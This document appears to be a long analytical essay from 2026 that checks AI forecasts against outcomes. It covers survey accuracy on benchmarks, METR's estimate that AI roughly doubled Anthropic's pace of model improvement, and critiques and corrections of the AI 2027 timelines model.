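The AI researchers' median of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late. They can't plausibly say now that the question was a poor test of AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic.

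### Some kinds of question were harder

The AI Digest survey is useful because it asked the same people about several kinds of outcome. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
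| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

Respondents did well on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was nearly double their median forecast. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects were harder to forecast partly because there was less good data to extrapolate. The errors went in both directions. Respondents expected far more public concern about AI than there was, and they were too optimistic about SWE-bench, as AI 2027 was.

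Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent a new threat. That was right as far as Epoch AI knew, but they overlooked how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

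Luck of this kind makes it hard to say that AI Digest's readers understood mathematics better than LEAP's experts, who predicted 31% for the same date. The two groups also started from different numbers, because AI Digest gave its readers OpenAI's own result for o3, while LEAP gave its experts Epoch AI's lower result of 19% for a different model.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter, as Lifland and Erdil do.

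### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared the groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He also counted AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

LEAP's results only partly support this order. The public usually predicted the slowest progress, but superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same answers on FrontierMath, the Millennium problems and time horizons. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. The 2022 tournament is much better evidence for putting superforecasters last.

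Todd's verdict on company leaders is generous. He says that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If it took 18, progress ran at 33% of the promised pace, well below the 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated for AI 2027 in 2025. The verdict also depends on which leaders he includes. Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was much more than slightly too fast.

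Todd's choice of questions may have favored his conclusion, since he relies heavily on mathematics and coding, where progress was fastest. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by this date.

A less obvious bias comes from scoring forecasts before their deadlines. A panel's forecast for 2030 is clearly too low once AI passes the predicted level, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until 2030. Any score taken in 2026 will therefore overrepresent underestimates among the known errors.

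LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The actual share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only about 13% by 2030, and the experts will have been too optimistic. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 23%.

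Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow helps vindicate him. But he also reports his own failures. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, below the median LEAP expert's 10%.

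One of the failures Todd reports may be smaller than it looks. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was his forecast for 2025, he missed by about nine points instead of more than sixty.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Todd says he erred partly because AI had started to improve faster around 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

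A compromise like this can produce large errors when growth compounds. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour. After two years it will be about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who assumes the midpoint, five and a half months, will predict about 21 hours, a third of the right answer if the faster trend continues. The midpoint was still a reasonable assumption when both trends were plausible, provided that the forecaster also gave a range wide enough to include 64 hours.

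LEAP's panelists seem to have made a different mistake in April 2026. The horizon would have to double every 216 days to get from 1.5 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is slower than even the old trend, since METR had measured a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. At the 131-day rate, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours, very close to the six hours Todd predicted.

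Todd's other reason is that he misread progress that was steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects two more points each year will predict 10% after another three years. If the score keeps doubling each year, it will be 32%.

A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so the odds, or the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are a better guide. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 41% at the end of the year, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The same multiplication over the next eight and a half months would have taken the score to about 67%. Extrapolating from the odds would have helped a lot, but it wouldn't have predicted the actual score of 94%. Either progress sped up again or the corrected problems made high scores easier to reach.

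The misreading doesn't explain the panel's forecast, because even extending past scores in a straight line would have been more accurate. The best FrontierMath score was 1% in June 2024 and 19% ten months later. At that rate it would reach about 77% by the end of 2027, but the median expert predicted 55%. The typical expert must have expected progress to slow. Some panelists gave this as their reason, and one wrote that the fastest progress was already over. Their concern was reasonable, since SWE-bench scores did level off in 2025, but it was wrong for FrontierMath.

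## Has AI begun to speed up AI research, as critics doubted?

The later chapters of AI 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and high scores on mathematics benchmarks don't show whether that is happening. In mid-2025 the best evidence favored the critics, because a randomized trial had found that AI slowed skilled programmers down. By November 2026 the evidence favored AI 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. But the public has seen little of METR's evidence, and there are serious objections to the guess.

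### What AI 2027 predicted, and the doubts

In the story, AI makes little difference to the pace of research until early 2026, when OpenBrain's algorithms begin to improve 50% faster. Companies also make progress by training models with more computing power, and AI doesn't directly speed up that kind of progress. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, total progress in early 2026 is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 times as fast as normal.

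Critics doubted that AI would be good enough at research to speed it up. Marcus didn't expect any company to have agents "great" at AI research by the end of 2025, and in September of that year Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Experts also disagreed with one another at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw the use of AI for research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Compilers, for example, save researchers a lot of time but never set off a loop in which each improvement made the next one come faster.

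Even people who took seriously the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research expected only a small effect in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran its trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The difference in completion time should therefore reflect the use of AI rather than differences between tasks or developers.

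Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developer thought it had taken about 80, which is too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The result cast serious doubt on programmers' own accounts of how much AI helped them, and it led the AI 2027 team to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. But the trial had only 16 participants, who had little to gain from a tool that knew their code less well than they did. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the gap between how much they felt it helped and its measured effect. The trial was good evidence that the models of early 2025 didn't speed up expert programmers, but it couldn't show how long that would last.

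### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that the experiment's results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

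Such refusals can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't speed up the rest. If the developer keeps the tasks AI speeds up out of the study, METR will measure no speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that some developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that recent models materially sped developers up, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

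Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the trial showed can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI had made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable then. METR's trial was running that month and found that AI slowed people down, though it studied different people.

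Comparing one AI with another is a better method because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and a program's running time is very easy to measure, but the result suggests that AI's help with research improved a lot during 2026, at least on work of this kind.

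### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these studies measured how fast a leading company was improving its models. METR tried to do that by having staff work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

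METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared growth in this benchmark score since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| How METR measured the change | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
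| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made as much progress in one year as 1.9 years at the earlier rate would have produced. METR concluded that the pace had probably doubled, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4, the most awkward number in the table. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis by Forecasting AI Futures, had raised nearly the opposite concern about Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic might optimize more for its internal benchmarks than for independent ones.

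The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The growth looks like a lasting acceleration only with Anthropic's internal models included, and outsiders can't test those.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop the pace from rising further. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the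 most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it said the information could help other AI developers speed up. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

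Despite the redactions, readers can see how METR's estimate of 1.9 varies with the method. But the reasons for the 80% are hidden, so readers have to take that figure as the judgment of people who saw the data. METR disclosed that one of these people had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to ask whether it was exaggerating its progress, but its earlier statements suggest it was not. In August it publicly put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an unpublished version of that risk report gave a central estimate just under two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version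 understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### From METR's estimate to a factor of 1.7

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the acceleration came from AI, since other causes say little about the loop. If the pace is g times the old one and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the AI-driven acceleration is about

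1 + s × (g − 1)

With METR's figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, close to the estimate of 1.7 Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November. In AI 2027, progress reaches that speed around April 2027, about five months later.

Lifland and colleagues hadn't expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November at less than 4%. The group moved its timelines earlier in response.

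The result depends heavily on both inputs, which are uncertain. The table uses METR's 80% and a lower share, 44%, that follows from an objection discussed below.

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | AI's share 44% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Most of these values are above the 1.25 that the story implies for early 2026, so AI 2027's prediction for that period looks roughly right, if perhaps a little early. The group used a factor of 1.2 for May 2026 in some of its calculations. It is much less certain that the world is now ahead of the story, because the true values would have to be close to METR's central figures.

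In AI 2027, AI has automated coding at OpenBrain by April 2027. METR found that AI at Anthropic still couldn't contribute to the most important parts of training without people. So either a large acceleration requires less automation than AI 2027 assumed, or METR overestimated AI's contribution.

### Why 1.7 is a bigger number than it looks

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a company whose staff become 1.7 times as productive doesn't make progress 1.7 times as fast.

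A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Better algorithms are only part of progress, so they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need computing power as well as people. If researchers' labor and computing power matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labor, so tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labor.

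The last step is to account for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra roughly guessed that Anthropic's researchers would now need to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace.

The table leaves out diminishing returns and assumes that algorithms account for half of normal progress.

| Productivity of research staff | Improvement in algorithms | Total progress |
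|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times as fast | 1.15 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Making staff 1.7 times as productive therefore speeds up overall progress by only 15%, and speeding it up 1.7 times would require staff almost six times as productive. This is also a demanding measure of productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares a fourfold speedup to a world without AI in which every technical employee does four hours of work in each hour. That would help more than hiring four times as many people, because a bigger team spends time coordinating and can't do every step in parallel.

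Kwa tried to estimate whether Anthropic's researchers were really six times as productive from the amount of code they wrote. In the second quarter of 2026, they wrote eight times as much as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, the standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. The result is about the same whether code and other work can replace each other or depend on each other. But AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

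In the same simple model, 2.5 gives a total pace of about 1.3, which fits the group's factor of 1.2 for May fairly well. For the pace to reach 1.7 by autumn, though, productivity would have had to more than double in a few months. This is possible, since Anthropic's models improved a lot in that time, but it is a big change to accept on mostly hidden evidence.

### Was it AI or more experiments?

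Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He then noticed that METR had ruled out growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Greenblatt's model implies that if experimental compute had grown to twice its usual trend, total progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

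Tadepalli thinks this very likely happened, since a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test should give them more computing power. Anthropic's staff described something like this, with one telling METR that they were no longer "bottlenecked on code" but only on ideas and compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, worked out how much credit AI would lose. In Greenblatt's model,

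software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If labor and compute increase by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration to AI, which lowers the AI-driven factor from 1.7 to 1.4.

This is a strong objection, but Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute either. His calculation assumes that the cost per unit of compute stays the same as Anthropic uses more. But chips are scarce, and Anthropic would have had to buy more or take some from training and from its customers. He acknowledges that AI's share returns to 80% if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling, but he doubts that it rises so steeply.

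The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole increase, partly indirectly. But how AI caused it matters for predicting an intelligence explosion, because a company can copy an AI researcher cheaply but has to build each new data center. The more an acceleration depends on extra chips, the sooner it should run into limits on money, power and chip production.

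### How much do researchers' own estimates prove?

Some public evidence for very high productivity comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight, which seems right given its trial and its earlier criticism of Anthropic's surveys. In May, METR (2026) had called the survey results in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

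Tadepalli tested a more modest factor of seven by asking what else a company would give up to keep it. In Greenblatt's model, losing AI would be as bad as losing 91% of experimental compute, because 7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8 and dividing compute by 10.8 removes 91% of it. Tadepalli suspects that few researchers at Anthropic would accept that trade.

In the survey described earlier, OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best models instead of using GPT-5.2. That implies a productivity factor of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.3, which would speed up total progress by only 10–12%. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for coding, and this estimate leaves out whatever it contributed. The respondents also worked at a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3, though not much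 higher.

He also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up on public benchmarks in late 2026 even though its research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. If help from AI now decided which lab was ahead, Google should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence, as he partly concedes, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have better unreleased models.

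### From faster research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's other main objection would hold even if METR's numbers were exactly right. METR studied how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but AI 2027's forecast also depends on automated researchers producing AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything. Many people with long timelines doubt that step because they think, as Narayanan argues, that AI will still need data from other fields that takes time to collect. METR's observations at Anthropic don't test whether AI will need such data.

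Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling of the pace from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back. That inference depends on the answer to Tadepalli's first objection. If Anthropic also greatly increased its experimental compute, nobody has yet seen how much extra labor can speed up research without more compute. Davidson thinks computing power could still become a limit later.

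The most basic limitation, which METR acknowledged, is that its estimate covers only well-specified tasks whose results a computer or another model can grade. METR was uncertain how progress on these tasks translates into ability at messier work, where OpenAI's internal data and METR's own tests of judgment both show agents doing much worse. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were close to saturated and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster than it is. However, Anthropic may be closer to automating research than the scores suggest.

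Given these caveats, the critics may still be right about superintelligence, but it is much harder to argue that AI is a minor aid to research. Even with the 1.4-fold pace and Tadepalli's lower share, AI was speeding up progress by about 20% by autumn 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment that researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement looks too confident a year later, although people still direct the work. Marcus's doubt about research agents was sound at the end of 2025, and most of the acceleration METR attributes to AI came later.

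## Were critics right that AI 2027's timelines were too short?

Critics have said since April 2025 that AI 2027's dates were too early. They were right about the timelines model published with the story, because its flaws made the date for a superhuman coder more than two years earlier. Nobody knows yet whether they were right about the dates themselves, and two of the best-known critics have since moved closer to the authors' views. People who agree that AI is speeding up AI research can still disagree by decades about when it will overtake human experts.

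### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, was the most detailed criticism of the model. One of its main objections was to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous time, n doublings take

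T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches T/(1 − r). With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the limit is 45 months. The first ten doublings take about 29 months, the next ten take about 10, and the infinitely many after that take about five and a half in total. The model's horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028.

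The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, which titotal thought made the curve very strange. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. Yet if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 250 hours, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, in 45 months instead of 29. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

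Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They agreed about the limit but said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings are supposed to get faster as AI becomes more capable. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need nearly 17 years for its first doubling (4.5/0.9³⁶ ≈ 200 months). This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't address the bigger problem that the date depends heavily on two numbers nobody knows well.

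| First doubling | Reduction per doubling | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 10% | April 2027 |
| 4.5 months | 15% | September 2027 |
| 4.5 months | 10% | December 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 8% | November 2029 |
| 9 months | 10% | September 2032 |

The first and last rows use the ends of the forecasters' 80% range for the doubling time. The forecasters allowed for that uncertainty, but the original model held the 10% fixed.

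### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The mistake with the largest effect was in how the model handled AI's help with research. Lifland estimated that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He meant the code to use a factor of 1.87 halfway between those points, but it used 3.06. titotal had exposed the problem by running the formula backwards, which gave factors below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had once slowed research down. Fixing this bug alone moved the model's median forecast nine months later.

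The best-known graph from AI 2027 was wrong in a different way, because its curve hadn't come from the forecasting model. The caption said each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the last, while the model used 10%. The team later found that the graph's code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, which made the curve too steep in 2025. Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared versions of this graph as evidence for the forecast when new AI models came out. The team correctly pointed out that the steeper curve had made their forecast harder to confirm, but readers who compared new AI models with the graph were still checking a different forecast from the one in the forecasting model.

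The team's preferred method was more complicated and also had problems. It was supposed to start from a curve fitted to RE-Bench benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Jurkovic thought AI would most likely reach the best human score, about 1.5, in mid-to-late 2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 1.13. The team said the fitted curve had informed their guesses, but they largely agreed that this step was pointless and dropped it from their next model.

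They also made changes suggested by Peter Johnson, another outside critic, and a few of their own. In the simpler model, with Lifland's numbers, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That is a large correction, but 30% is still high enough to take seriously. Lifland's own median was already 2030, partly to allow for mistakes like these.

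The AI 2027 forecasters stood by the possibility that growth in AI's time horizon would accelerate, and said they should have given it more weight than the original 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed however long the task takes a person, so its horizon would be infinite. They imagined a coder sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts while an ordinary coder made one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), though the coder must be able to tell which.

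This is a reasonable defense of infinite horizons, which titotal had found absurd. However, it only implies that growth must accelerate at some point before AI becomes that capable. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial acceleration would start at horizons of weeks to months, whereas in the model it could start at 15 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months until it reached 40 hours, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach 250 hours in November 2028, only a month earlier than with no acceleration.

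By August 2026 the team had come close to titotal's position on how much to rely on time horizons to date automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because disagreements about acceleration led to vastly different predictions. The team now gave most weight to coding uplift, where the exact shape of the curve matters less. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.5 times as fast, the date would be five months later. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, so relying on it added uncertainty about the data.

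### Which curve was closest?

titotal's critique included six curves that a forecaster could defend using the same data, though titotal endorsed none of them. The curves reached Jurkovic's threshold at dates from mid-2026 to never. Two have already failed because they projected 250 hours in mid-2026. One was the version of AI 2027's central curve that includes AI's help.

The table compares some simpler curves with an estimate of the best 80% horizon in November 2026. The curves all start from 15 minutes in March 2025 and leave out any speedup from AI.

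| Assumption | 80% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | 1.8 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 5.4 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 12 hours |
| Estimated actual value | 7–10 hours |

The actual value is uncertain because it is inferred from the 50% horizon. It falls between the values expected from steady and from accelerating growth, so these twenty months don't settle the argument about infinity, but they do count against the seven-month trend. Because there were only 11 data points, titotal had agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than a steady exponential. That choice was statistically sensible, but it would have produced a much worse forecast than AI 2027's central assumptions with the speedup left out.

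If the 80% horizon doubles about every four months, it will reach 250 hours in mid-2028. That is earlier than the corrected model's median for a superhuman coder, although that median also includes time to make the AI cheap and fast. But a superhuman coder may need to do much more than complete METR's tasks, as titotal also warned.

The critique offered no alternative date. One of titotal's few confident claims was that a "software-only singularity", in which better software alone sets off an intelligence explosion, would not work. This claim directly contradicts AI 2027, and neither the bug fixes nor the time horizons test it.

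### The critics who expected bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Dwarkesh Patel expected missing abilities to hold AI back however quickly its scores improved, so their argument didn't depend on finding a mistake in AI 2027's model.

The critics' forecasts from spring 2025 contain few predictions that events in 2025 and 2026 could contradict. Besiroglu's rate of one major new ability every three years works out to only about half an ability between April 2025 and December 2026. Erdil's date of about 2045 is even harder to check this early. Patel came closest to a testable claim when he doubted that agents would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. He looks mostly right, because agents still needed a lot of supervision in autumn 2026, although their scores on computer-use tests had risen quickly.

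Erdil and Patel have both changed their forecasts.

| | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Even odds that AI can learn on the job like a person by 2032 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI can do any remote job in about 2045 | Median of 2040 for full automation |

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers and considering what it implied for AI research. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In his view, automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that superintelligence would follow by 2030, and plausibly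 as early as 2027.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity. He adds that people are "totally wrong" to assume a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. His new forecast depends on automated research removing such limits quickly, which is much the same argument Kokotajlo made in his reply to Patel in June 2025. Patel was right about what models lacked in 2025, but he now expects AI to overcome the problem much sooner than he did then.

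Patel's change of mind isn't independent evidence for the authors' view. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped him research and write a significant part of the essay. Patel also cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, which had just led the authors to change their own forecasts.

Erdil's forecast remains further from AI 2027's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even Erdil's probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

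If the intelligence explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's two numbers imply a 20% chance of full automation before 2029 and another 30% between then and 2040. That is about 10% a year for the next two years and less than 3% a year afterwards. He seems to think that AI may soon automate its own improvement, but that full automation will probably take a long time if it doesn't, which would explain the drop.

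He also thinks that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts will be much easier to score than his date of 2040. The video game forecast is also more optimistic than Marcus has been, since learning new video games is one of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

### The authors' own dates moved later, then earlier

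Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020. Over the next five years it stayed between 2027 and 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and had fallen to 2031 by the time AI 2027 appeared. AI Futures Project published both histories, and the table shows how the medians changed after that.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
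| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved to 2033 partly because the timelines model was corrected after critics found mistakes in it. He was also responding to METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down, which made the evidence that AI was speeding up research look weaker. AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Both changes brought the team closer to its critics during 2025.

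The reversal began in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo and Lifland both now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

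Cutting his threshold by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate. This part of the change in his forecast came from his judgment of a model rather than from the measured trend, and another forecaster could look at the same results and leave the threshold alone.

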